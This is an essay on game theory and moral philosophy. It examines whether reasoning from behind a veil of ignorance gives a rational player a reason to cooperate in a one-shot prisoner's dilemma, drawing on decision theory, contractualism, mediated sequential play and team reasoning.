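# Cooperating in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma from Behind a Veil of Ignorance

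## What is the argument for cooperating from behind a veil of ignorance?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for its possible applications to nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker gave the game its name and a story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences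 on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

Most game theorists conclude that a rational player defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some philosophers and decision theorists have looked for a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on kindness, fear of revenge or an enforceable contract. One candidate uses the veil of ignorance, a device from political philosophy. A player who did not yet know which of the two players he was would want both to cooperate. The argument is that he should now do what he would have bound himself to do behind the veil.

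### The game

The standard payoffs run from 4 (best) to 0 (worst). The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use exactly these numbers, and all later examples keep to them unless other figures appear.

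If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating for Row, meaning that it gives him a higher payoff whatever Column does, and by symmetry the same is true for Column. Row doesn't need to know Column's payoffs or have any view about her character to reach this conclusion. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability *p*, his expected payoff is 3*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by one unit at every value of *p*.

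A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only his own. The only one in this game is mutual defection, where a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, either could move from 3 to 4 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, he could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet mutual cooperation is Pareto-better than mutual defection, meaning better for at least one player and worse for none. Here it is better for both, since each gets 3 instead of 1.

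"One-shot" means that the two players play once and, in the words of the blog Technically Exists (2024), "never interact again". This matters because repetition is the usual explanation of why people cooperate in such games. If the players meet round after round with no fixed end, each can follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect forever. With the standard payoffs, a player who defects then gains one unit now but loses two in every later round. That is enough to keep both cooperating if each values a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff now.

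This fails when both players know which round is last. Scott Alexander gives the example of a hundred rounds in Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014). Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. Defecting in round 99 then can't make round 100 any worse, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. The one-shot game consists of only that last round. The players never meet again, no third party hears what they did, and nobody can punish them later. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war, which two sides fight only once, as an example of a game without repetition.

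Real people often cooperate in the laboratory anyway. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that somewhat more than half of first-time players do. He thinks they cooperate out of habit, because the experiment triggers a social norm they learned from repeated dealings in ordinary life, where people who defect suffer for it. Subjects who play repeatedly against new opponents gradually move towards defection. He cites two surveys of experiments on public goods, which are similar to the dilemma but have many players, in which 90 percent of subjects ended up contributing nothing. Other economists think that the subjects cooperate because they care about one another. Under either explanation, the finding doesn't settle what a player has reason to do. It also raises the question of whether those subjects were in a prisoner's dilemma at all.

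### What the payoffs already include

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the usual illustration isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because readers can't really pretend to care nothing for their accomplice. Most of us would feel at least a little bad about walking free while an accomplice served three years, two of them added by our own testimony. For someone who feels bad enough about it, defecting against a cooperator is no longer the best outcome, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

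His replacement puts humanity against a paperclip maximizer, an agent that values only the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that can also be used to make paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the maximizer gets two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion live and the maximizer gets no paperclips. If only the maximizer defects, nobody is cured and it gets three. If both defect, one billion live and it gets one. Few readers feel any need to be fair to the maximizer, and it is hard to believe that a billion people should die for two paperclips. Still, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, as the robbers did.

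A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin replied that the entries in a payoff table are supposed to sum up everything a player cares about, including how things go for the other player. Yudkowsky agreed. His complaint was that examples in dollars or years of prison don't make this clear to beginners.

Suppose the numbers in the table were dollars, and Row valued each dollar of Column's at some fraction *w* of his own. Against a cooperator, cooperating would be worth 3 + 3*w* to him and defecting 4. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 4*w* and defecting 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better in both cases whenever *w* is more than one third. A player with that much sympathy has an easy decision, but his payoffs are different from the numbers in the table. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs already include any sympathy, and defecting still dominates.

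This rules out a simple version of the veil argument, in which the veil makes people cooperate only by changing what they want. Imagining yourself in another person's place is a good way to come to care about them, but the argument is interesting only if it gives a reason to cooperate to a player whose wants are still exactly those in the payoff table.

### The veil and three decision theories

A veil of ignorance is a standpoint from which one chooses without knowing which of the affected agents one is. In the version of the economist John Harsanyi, the chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone affected. In John Rawls's original position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, the parties agree on principles of justice for their society while knowing general facts about economics and psychology but nothing about their own class, talents or aims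 in life. (The two men disagreed about what people would choose there.)

Contractualists try to derive morality from an agreement that even selfish people would sign. They use the veil because some people are too well placed to sign without it. Alexander imagines a hundred men numbered by strength, in a world where a god enforces every oath. Somebody proposes a ban on oppression in which the stronger man gains one unit and the weaker man loses one. Mr. 25 favors the ban because he wins a quarter of his encounters and loses the rest, which leaves him down fifty units after a hundred of them. Mr. 99 opposes it because he comes out ninety-eight units ahead. A man judging the ban ex ante, before he learns his number, would have no such stake. He would gain nothing on average from this kind of oppression, and he would expect to lose from any kind that harms the victim more than it benefits the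 oppressor. Alexander then raises the obvious objection that no veil exists, and that a king who knows he is king would like to go on oppressing people.

A much thinner veil is enough for the prisoner's dilemma. The chooser knows the payoff table and the rules, but not whether he will be Row or Column. With an equal chance of each, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to him and mutual defection 1. If one player defects and the other cooperates, he gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, or 2 on average, so he ranks mutual cooperation first.

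That ranking depends on the numbers. If the 4 is replaced with 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the lopsided arrangement now averages 3.5, and a chooser who goes by averages would prefer it to universal cooperation, which gives 3. This can't happen in a symmetric game if the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of the best and worst payoffs. The standard payoffs meet this condition, because mutual cooperation gives 3 and the average is 2.

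Reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance establishes which outcome we prefer, but choosing an action also requires a decision theory. Three decision theories come up often in this debate.

- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** choose the action whose causal effects are best in expectation.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** choose the action that, taken as evidence about the world, gives the best expectation.
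- **Updateless decision theory (UDT):** follow the policy that looked best before one's observations came in.

When facing an exact psychological copy of himself, a CDT agent defects because his choice has no effect on what the copy does, but an EDT agent cooperates because his cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates too. UDT is especially relevant to the veil because learning which player you are counts as an observation.

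### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Not knowing which player I will be, I prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. From that standpoint I would bind both players to cooperate.
3. A rational agent acts as it would have bound itself to act.
4. So a rational agent cooperates.

The first step looks like the safest, and it is plainly true with the standard payoffs. But Row prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 even when he knows that he is Row, and so does Column when she knows that she is Column. Unlike Alexander's king, neither has a stronger position to protect. It is therefore unclear whether not knowing which player you will be is enough for the argument, or whether it adds nothing. The step also gets harder when the two players are not alike. Someone who might be either a human being or a paperclip maximizer has to compare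 the value of lives with the value of paperclips before he can prefer any outcome on average.

Step 2 assumes that a single decision fixes both players' actions, but in the game as described, each player decides only his own. If the person behind the veil could bind only the player he turns out to be, he would face the same comparison as before, 3*p* for cooperating against 3*p* + 1 for defecting, and would have no reason to bind himself to cooperate. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain how one decision could fix both actions. One possibility is that the players can choose as a group even without a contract. Another is that two people who reason alike are in effect making one choice, which is the idea behind Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality".

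Most of the philosophical difficulty is in step 3. The precommitment is hypothetical. The agent never made it but would have if asked at the right moment, so it is unclear why the agent should keep it. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar difficulty for Rawls, objecting that only actual agreements can oblige anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls answered that the original position was not meant to impose new obligations but "to help us work out what we now think" about justice, and that a person who already has convictions about justice is committed to what follows from them. That may well be a good answer for Rawls, but it helps little here, because a player in a true prisoner's dilemma need not have any convictions about fairness to the other side. A defender of step 3 does better to appeal to something like UDT, which holds that good decision-making consists in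 keeping to the earlier policy. The defender then has to say how much the agent must be ignorant of when it picks the policy, since an agent choosing with different knowledge may pick a different one.

Step 4 follows only if "what it would have bound itself to do" means its own share of a bargain that binds both. Anyone testing the conclusion also has to separate the veil's effect from other causes of cooperation. Players who can make real commitments, or read one another's strategies before acting, may well cooperate for reasons unrelated to the veil.

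### The orthodox reply

A game theorist can accept much of this. If somebody offered Row and Column an enforceable contract to cooperate, both would sign, and they would be right to. But the contract would make it a different game. In the actual game there is no contract, and each player has an action that yields one unit more whatever the other does. On this view, saying that a rational player takes that action adds almost nothing to the description of the game. Binmore, joking about the quarrels among his colleagues, asks what a game theorist can do in the prisoner's dilemma "but seek to make his best reply" to what the others have chosen.

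One complaint is that "rational" players end up with 1 each while "irrational" ones get 3. The orthodox answer is that this compares pairs of players, and no player can choose which pair to be in. Against any given opponent, a defector gets more than a cooperator would. Nor was the poor joint result an embarrassing discovery. A later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the game theorist Howard Raiffa, who thought economists had probably known long before 1950 that dominant strategies could leave everyone worse off.

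The reply has a constructive side, and I think it is the more persuasive part.

 

Isaac King's post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that two fully rational players must decide alike and so should cooperate. In a comment on the post, a man who teaches game theory at Smith College describes an exercise for his students. Two cities are at war. Before the decisive battle, a demon offers one city a large gain in killing power, and an equal loss for the enemy, if it sacrifices ten children. The demon is honest and says that the other city is getting the same offer. Each city does better by accepting, whatever the other does. Both accept, twenty children die, and the balance of forces does not change. The teacher thinks the case helps to explain how the First World War came about. If theorists redefined rationality so that both cities refused, they would lose this explanation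 and much of the reason for teaching the game.

They might also stop looking for remedies. Binmore gives the example of tax audits, which exist because economists who design institutions assume that somebody will eventually exploit any loophole and that others will copy him. If the tax authority stopped auditing returns because it believed people are cooperative by nature, Binmore expects that public services would soon run short of money. On this view, the right response to a prisoner's dilemma is to change the game by adding an audit, a treaty or a second round.

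Another comment under King's post sharpens the point with a variant of the game. Both players submit their moves, a random draw picks one of them, and the other player's move changes to match, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Row's move determines the outcome half the time, so cooperating is worth one unit more to him than defecting, whatever Column submits, which is the exact reverse of the ordinary game. The commenter objects that an account of rationality that treats the two games as the same defines away the problem of coordination, which is real in the ordinary game because nothing ties the moves together. The veil argument is open to this objection because step 2 treats the moves as tied.

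Part of the reply concerns what "rational" means. The Smith College teacher defines a dominant strategy as one that a rational player always plays, and he admits that he is "kind of cheating by trying to win through definitions". King uses "rationality" to mean the ability to make decisions that get an agent what it wants, and under that definition it is an open question whether dominance reasoning is always rational. Flood and Dresher also departed from the orthodox view, and they seem to have been interested in the game because they believed it was a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

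But the reply doesn't depend on the definition. When Row chooses, he knows which player he is, and if nothing links his choice to Column's, cooperating is certain to leave him one unit worse off. He can agree that he would have wanted both players bound to cooperate, and would even have given something up to bind them, but they weren't bound. Unless step 3 is true, he can accept the first two steps and defect without contradicting himself.

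## Is it enough not to know which player you will be?

Step 2 of the argument moves the decision to cooperate back to a moment before Row knew he was Row. Whether this helps depends on what he gets to decide at that moment. He might set both players' actions, or only write instructions for himself. People use the phrase "behind a veil of ignorance" for both situations, but with the standard payoffs the two lead to opposite results.

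### One person chooses for both

Suppose one person chooses the actions of both Row and Column, and a fair coin then decides which player he will be. His expected payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does, so he makes both cooperate.

If he knew he would be Row, he would make Row defect and Column cooperate, and he would get 4. The coin removes that temptation because he is as likely to be the victim of this arrangement as to benefit from it.

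Harsanyi used the veil in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his chooser knows everybody's desires and circumstances but not which person he is, and picks whatever satisfies those desires best overall. The encyclopedia stresses that Rawls's original position is instead an agreement among the members of a society, not the judgment of one person. But the philosopher János Kis (2002) explains in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* why the number of people behind Rawls's veil hardly matters. People who know nothing particular about themselves have the same interests and find the same arguments convincing. If one of them would choose a set of principles as the best for himself, so would all the others, and they have nothing to bargain about. Rawls could therefore treat the choice as that of "one person selected at random".

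That inference is fine for the question Rawls was asking. His parties choose principles that will govern everybody and jointly commit to them, so each option already covers the conduct of the whole society. Since the parties are interchangeable, they will all pick the same option. It doesn't follow that a player in the prisoner's dilemma can choose what both players do, because the only options are "I cooperate" and "I defect", and neither covers the other player's action.

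### Two people choose, each for himself

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people, Adam and Eve, plays as Row. Before the toss, each privately writes a plan for what to do as Row and what to do as Column. Adam has the same information as the single chooser did. He knows the payoff table but not his role. The only difference is that each plan determines only its writer's move.

His expected payoffs are as follows.

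| Adam's plan | Eve cooperates in both roles | Eve defects in one role | Eve defects in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in both roles** | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Defect in one role** | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Defect in both roles** | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The 1.5 is Adam's average payoff when he always cooperates and Eve defects only as Row. Half the time Adam is Row, Eve cooperates as Column, and he gets 3. The other half he is Column, Eve defects as Row, and he gets 0.

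In every column, Adam gains half a unit for each role in which he switches from cooperating to defecting, because the switch gains him one unit when he has that role, and he has it half the time. Defecting in both roles therefore beats cooperating in both by one unit, whatever Eve has written. This holds even if the coin is biased. If it made Adam Row nine times out of ten, the two gains would be 0.9 and 0.1, which still add up to 1. Eve can reason the same way, so both plan to defect in both roles, and each gets 1.

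Not knowing your role can change your decision only if different roles call for different decisions. Row and Column have the same reason to defect, so someone who might be either of them has that reason too. Adam and Eve's being interchangeable guarantees only that the same plan is best for both, and that plan is to defect. A commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* remarked that an appeal to symmetry can't rule out mutual defection, because mutual defection is also symmetric.

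A defender might answer that two people in identical positions will make identical choices, so Adam should treat his own plan as deciding Eve's. That may be right, but it is a claim about how their choices are correlated, and two players who know their roles could make it too.

The veil has little effect, yet it seems natural that it should lead to cooperation, perhaps because people behind a veil tend to think, "I might be the one who gets hurt." Adam might be hurt by a defection, but only by Eve's. When he is Row, his defection hurts Eve. When he is Column, Eve's defection hurts him, and nothing in his plan affects what she does.

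Under a different lottery, Adam could end up with the payoff of the player he defected against. Suppose Adam acts as Row and Eve as Column, and a coin decides only afterwards who collects Row's payoff and who collects Column's. Each now expects the average of the two payoffs in whichever cell they reach. If Eve cooperates, Adam expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. If she defects, he expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperation now dominates defection by one unit, although the two still choose separately and have no binding agreement.

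But this lottery gives each player an equal stake in both payoffs, which is the same as caring about the other player as much as about oneself. With the standard payoffs, caring a little more than a third as much about the other player as about oneself was already enough to end the dilemma. So the thought "I might be the one my defection hurts" gives a reason to cooperate, but only by changing what the players stand to gain, since in a true prisoner's dilemma Row keeps Row's payoff.

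### Tying the moves together

The Smith College teacher proposed the matched-move game in the comments on King's post. Both players still choose a move, but one of them, picked at random, has their move changed to match the other's. If Adam and Eve choose differently, they are equally likely to end up in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so each has an expected payoff of 2.

| Adam submits | Eve submits "cooperate" | Eve submits "defect" |
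|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 1 |

These are Adam's expected payoffs, and Eve's are the same in every cell, so cooperating dominates for both.

The single chooser faced the same three numbers, but his 2 was the average of 4 and 0, while here it is the average of 3 and 1. (If the 4 were a 7, he would expect 3.5 from the lopsided arrangement, while the matched-move game would still give 2.) In both situations, nobody can secure the 4 for himself at the other's expense. In the ordinary game, the chance to do so is the whole attraction of defecting against a cooperator. Assuming that the person behind the veil sets both actions replaces the ordinary game with one like this.

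King didn't see why the difference mattered. He granted that a real person would be more likely to cooperate in the matched-move game, but he compared the change to replacing the bishops in chess with small pieces of rotting meat, which might put people off without making it a different game. I don't think the comparison works. A bishop made of meat still moves diagonally, so every move has the same result as before. But a player who submits "defect" against a cooperator gets 3 or 1 in the matched-move game, instead of the 4 he would get in the ordinary game.

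Readers of another LessWrong post, *Other prespective on resolving the prisoner's dilemma*, discussed the same issue. One objection was that if the unequal outcomes are impossible, the players aren't in a prisoner's dilemma and are "just" choosing between cake and death. A commenter, Vaniver, agreed but said that the goal was to replace the dilemma with such an easy choice. He added that different strategies achieve this in different situations, and that all of them modify the game.

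This seems the right way to read step 2. It is reasonable to prefer the easier game, and two people who could turn their dilemma into it should do so. But preferring it doesn't change the game they are in. Anyone who relies on step 2 has to explain what links the moves of players who are still in the ordinary game, and the players' ignorance of their roles doesn't link them.

### When ignorance does help

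Real ignorance can support cooperation between two separate choosers in a version of the dilemma where the players don't move at the same time. The economist Ko Nishihara showed in *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (1997) that cooperation can be an equilibrium if chance decides the order of moves and the players have incomplete information about that order. Bruno Salcedo, another economist, explains the two-player case with a story about a lawyer.

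The story comes from *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo, 2012). Two suspects get the usual offer from the prosecutor. The law obliges them to confess, so no court would enforce a contract to stay silent, and neither can delegate the decision. They can still hire a lawyer to schedule their separate meetings with the prosecutor and attend them. The suspects instruct him to choose the order at random. He must advise each of them to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case he must advise confessing, and he must tell them nothing else.

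Suppose Adam hears the lawyer's advice to stay silent. He can't tell whether he is going first or Eve has already gone and stayed silent. If he expects her to follow the advice, he can reason as follows.

- If he stays silent, Eve does too, or already has. He gets 3.
- If he confesses and he is first, the lawyer advises Eve to confess. She does, since this gives her 1 instead of 0. He gets 1.
- If he confesses and he is second, Eve has already stayed silent. He gets 4.

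The two positions are equally likely, so confessing is worth (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 to him, less than the 3 he gets by staying silent. With other payoffs, the arrangement supports cooperation as long as the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for mutual defection. In Salcedo's equivalent version of this condition, the gain from defecting alone, here 4 − 3 = 1, must be no more than the loss to each player when both defect, here 3 − 1 = 2.

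This requires no contract, later round, payments between the players or unusual decision theory. Dominance reasoning compares Adam's two actions while holding Eve's fixed, but here his confession may reach her before she acts and change what she does. A causal decision theorist can therefore justify staying silent.

Cooperation depends on the clients not knowing the order. If the lawyer told them, whoever went second after a silent partner would know that confessing was safe and would take the 4. Whoever went first would foresee this, expect 0 from silence, and confess. Not knowing the order makes each client worry about retaliation, though only the one who goes first could face it.

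Adam and Eve don't have to be equally likely to go first. If Adam goes first with probability *q*, his expected payoff from confessing is *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*, which is no more than 3 when *q* is at least one third. The same holds for Eve, so cooperation holds as long as neither goes first more than two-thirds of the time.

The lawyer makes cooperation possible, but he can't guarantee it. A client might plan to follow the lawyer's advice, or might plan to confess no matter what.

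| Adam's plan | Eve follows the advice | Eve always confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the advice** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Always confess** | 2.5 | 1 |

If Adam expects Eve to follow the advice, he should follow it too, and if he expects her to confess regardless, he should confess. Game theorists call this pattern the Stag Hunt, which Binmore (2007) presents alongside the prisoner's dilemma as a second toy game in *The Origins of Fair Play*. Nishihara (1999), in *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves*, examined how slight mistakes by the players and deviations by coalitions affect the cooperative equilibrium. With two players and the standard payoffs, the equilibrium can withstand slight mistakes, because Adam does better by following the advice whenever he thinks Eve is more likely than not to follow it.

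The method also has a limit, because only the player who moves first can face retaliation, and the two players can't both move first. Salcedo proves that a mediator of this general kind could produce any outcome the players can reach in equilibrium without contracts, repetition or side payments. So when the condition on the payoffs fails, no arrangement without those three things can make full cooperation an equilibrium. If the 4 is replaced with 5.5, for example, confessing averages 3.25, which is more than 3, and any change to the odds that deterred Adam would fail to deter Eve. A single chooser behind a veil would still want mutual cooperation, because he would average only 2.75 from the lopsided arrangement. So even players who really don't know the order can't always reach the outcome he would choose.

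The lawyer's scheme gives the veil argument limited support, because the two involve different kinds of ignorance. Until he has acted, Adam really does not know whether Eve can still respond, and that affects the consequences of confessing. Row's ignorance in the veil argument is imaginary, since he knows that he is Row. Even if he forgot, he would still gain one unit by defecting in either role. The lawyer's scheme also needs someone who can control the timing, see what each client does and pass on the news of a confession, which nobody can do if two players move simultaneously in separate cells. Salcedo concedes that letting a mediator control the timing of choices might be a strong assumption.

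### The contract both would sign anyway

Now suppose an outsider offers Row and Column a binding contract to cooperate, which takes effect only if both sign. Each knows which player they are. Without the contract, they play the ordinary game and both defect. If Column signs, Row gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If she doesn't, his signature makes no difference. Signing can therefore help him and can't hurt him, and the same is true for her.

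If the two players don't yet know their roles, their calculation stays the same. Signing gives each of them 3 instead of 1 whether they turn out to be Row or Column, so they don't need to average the payoffs across roles.

| | No binding agreement | Contract that binds both |
|---|---|---|
| **Players know their roles** | 1 each | 3 each |
| **Players don't know their roles** | 1 each | 3 each |

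The contract accounts for the whole difference. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) expects his Adam and Eve to settle on mutual cooperation if they talk beforehand, "whether behind a veil of ignorance or not". If they are irrevocably committed to the agreement, they cooperate. If they aren't, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat. Binmore thinks it was wishful thinking for Rawls and Harsanyi to assume that people are committed to a deal they would have struck in the original position.

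In *The Origins of Fair Play*, first given as a lecture in 2006, Binmore identifies the veil of ignorance with the blindfold worn by the traditional figure of Justice. He uses her sword to raise the question of enforcement, which he says moral philosophers often neglect. If cooperation can be enforced in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the players don't need the veil.

The veil can matter when people's positions are unequal. In Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex, the strongest men oppose a ban on oppression even though a god would enforce it, and a veil would change their minds. Row and Column have no such disagreement, since both do better with the contract than without it.

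If Row knows his role, he could hold out for a better contract. He might propose that they toss a coin, with both cooperating on heads, and Row defecting while Column cooperates on tails. This would give him 3.5 on average and Column 1.5. Column would still prefer it to mutual defection, so she might sign if she had no other offer. A person who didn't know his role would average 2.5 under this contract and would insist on the one where both always cooperate. So the veil rules out some bargains that are possible when players know their roles.

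But Column can make the mirror image of Row's demand, and nothing in the payoff table favors his demand over hers. Binmore describes three ways of predicting or judging a bargain. The Nash bargaining solution predicts what rational people would agree to face to face, given their bargaining power. With equal power, it picks the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains. The utilitarian solution maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, and the egalitarian solution gives them gains in proportion to their weights. The plain contract gives each player a gain of 2 over mutual defection, so the product is 4 and the payoffs sum to 6. Row's contract gives gains of 2.5 and 0.5, so the product is 1.25 and the payoffs sum to 5. With equal power and equal weights, all three solutions select mutual cooperation. Row and Column can agree to it knowing who they are, provided that something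 makes the agreement binding.

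## Can the players choose as a group without a contract?

Several economists and philosophers think Row and Column can choose as a group without a contract if each compares pairs of actions, one for each player, instead of just their own two actions. Row would ask which pair is best and then do his part of it. John Harsanyi developed this idea as a theory of morality, Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden as a theory of how people reason in teams, and John Roemer as a theory of cooperation inspired by Kant. With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation is the best pair in all three theories. The theories differ on what Row has to want to reach that conclusion, and on what he should do if Column may be thinking only of herself.

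### One rule for everybody who follows it

Utilitarians want to maximize social utility. Harsanyi measures it from behind his veil, so in this game it is the average of the two payoffs. An act utilitarian takes what other utilitarians do as given and chooses the act that produces the most social utility in his situation. A rule utilitarian, as Harsanyi (1985) defines him in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy, and he follows the rule that would produce the most social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations.

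Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, used a model of this kind to test a claim by the philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons that the two theories are equivalent, and concluded that they aren't. One reason is that moral rules, such as the duty to keep promises, affect people's expectations of one another and their incentives. This effect does little to help in a one-shot dilemma, because a self-interested Column who expects Row to cooperate still gains by defecting. But Harsanyi also used three voting examples to argue that the theories differ even if we ignore expectations and incentives and consider only how well people coordinate.

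With the standard payoffs, this difference disappears. Cooperating raises the average by one whatever Column does, so an act utilitarian cooperates without assuming that she will do the same. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) gives a dilemma in which the assumption matters. Defecting against a cooperator yields 10, mutual cooperation 8, mutual defection 6, and cooperating against a defector 0.

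| Average payoff | Standard payoffs | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 8 |
| **Only one cooperates** | 2 | 5 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 1 | 6 |

In the second game, an act utilitarian who expects Column to defect will defect too, because cooperating would lower the average from 6 to 5. Two act utilitarians can therefore both defect, for an average of 6, if each expects the other to. Rule utilitarians avoid this because each compares only "we both cooperate" with "we both defect" and picks the first.

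Harsanyi's model has no contract and no penalty for breaking the rule. Instead, it assumes that all utilitarians use the same strategy, so a rule utilitarian doesn't consider breaking the rule while the others keep it.

The assumption doesn't extend to people who aren't utilitarians. Suppose Row knows that Column is self-interested and will defect. With the standard payoffs, he should still cooperate, because that raises the average payoff from 1 to 2, even though he gets nothing. In the second game, the best rule for him would be to cooperate with fellow utilitarians and defect against her. The philosopher Donald Regan made this kind of adjustment the central principle of his theory. According to Gold and Sugden, Regan says each of us should join whoever else is cooperating and produce the best consequences we can, given how the rest behave.

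### "What should we do?"

A player who uses team reasoning asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and doesn't have to be a utilitarian to do so. Gold and Sugden set out this reasoning as an argument with explicit premises, which for Row goes as follows:

1. I am a member of the group made up of Row and Column.
2. It is common knowledge between us that each identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single objective.
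3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that mutual cooperation, and nothing else, makes it as high as possible.
5. So I should cooperate.

Something is common knowledge if both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If Row were the only member of the group, the same argument would be ordinary individual reasoning.

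The best evidence that people reason like this comes from a much easier game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. In experiments the overwhelming majority choose high, and choosing low seems absurd. Yet standard game theory can't derive this from the players' rationality. It implies only that a player should choose high if he expects the other to choose high, and low if he expects low. A team reasoner chooses high because he sees that the best outcome for the pair is for both to choose it, and he does his part.

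Hi-Lo also shows how team reasoning differs from caring about the other player. Suppose that Row and Column in the second game each want the highest average payoff but still decide as individuals. Each now gets 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they differ, so the game has the same structure as Hi-Lo. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so their concern for each other hasn't solved the problem. Gold and Sugden conclude that the players' view of who is acting has to change as well as their payoffs.

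Binmore has called this sort of argument for cooperating "a wrong analysis of the wrong game" because defecting dominates. Gold and Sugden accept this for a player who sees the game as a problem "for me". They say the numbers in the payoff table describe what each player wants when acting as an individual, and that a player who sees a problem "for us" may be pursuing something else.

### When does a player think as "we"?

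According to Bacharach, a player reasons as a team member if the concept "we" comes to mind when he thinks about the game. This is more likely if the game has an equilibrium that is worse for both players than something else they could do together. The prisoner's dilemma has this feature, but a player may instead be struck by the thought that the other could double-cross him, and this may stop him from identifying with the group. Bacharach compared the dilemma to the drawing that some people see as a duck and others as a rabbit.

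Bacharach thought that a player doesn't choose to identify with the group, although someone else can prompt it, for example by asking "Would you like to dance?" Other writers give the player more choice. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a group by publicly expressing a commitment to it. Susan Hurley thought that rationality requires us to ask which unit of agency would be best in the circumstances and to help bring it about.

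Row may think as "we" while Column thinks only as "I". Bacharach allows for this by assuming that each player identifies with the group with probability *ω* (omega), independently of the other, and that anyone who does identify with it knows this probability. A player who doesn't identify with the group defects. A team reasoner looks for the best plan for the group, knowing that each member may fail to carry it out.

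Take the plan "cooperate if you think as 'we'", and let the group's payoff be the average. With the standard payoffs, both players cooperate with probability *ω*², only one does with probability 2*ω*(1 − *ω*), and neither does with probability (1 − *ω*)². The plan is therefore worth

3*ω*² + 2 × 2*ω*(1 − *ω*) + (1 − *ω*)² = 1 + 2*ω*

to the group. A plan to defect is worth 1, so cooperating is better for every *ω* above zero. Even if Row is almost certain that Column will defect, he should cooperate, because one cooperator is better for the group than none. In the second game, where one cooperator is worse for the group than none, the same calculation gives 4*ω*² − 2*ω* + 6 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. Cooperating is then better only if *ω* is more than one half. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, gives a general formula for this threshold.

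According to Gold and Sugden, Bacharach offered his theory to explain why some laboratory subjects cooperate in a one-shot dilemma and others defect. It would also explain why some people find it obvious that one should cooperate while others find the opposite equally obvious.

Sugden objects to a theory on which team reasoners can be "suckered" in this way. He thinks that the point of reasoning as a team is mutual advantage, so nobody should end up worse off by it, and the group's objective can't simply be the sum of the payoffs. His team reasoners act only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough other countries have ratified it. The assurance could come from public promises, or from long experience of how people behave, as when strangers in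 a town usually give directions to anyone who asks. (David Gauthier, too, recommends cooperating with fellow cooperators, though his argument depends on being able to recognize them.)

It is not clear how two strangers in separate cells would get this assurance. If they know nothing about each other and have no relevant custom to rely on, Sugden's version gives them no reason to cooperate. Bacharach's version does, but it implies that Row should cooperate with someone who will probably defect.

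### The action each would like both to take

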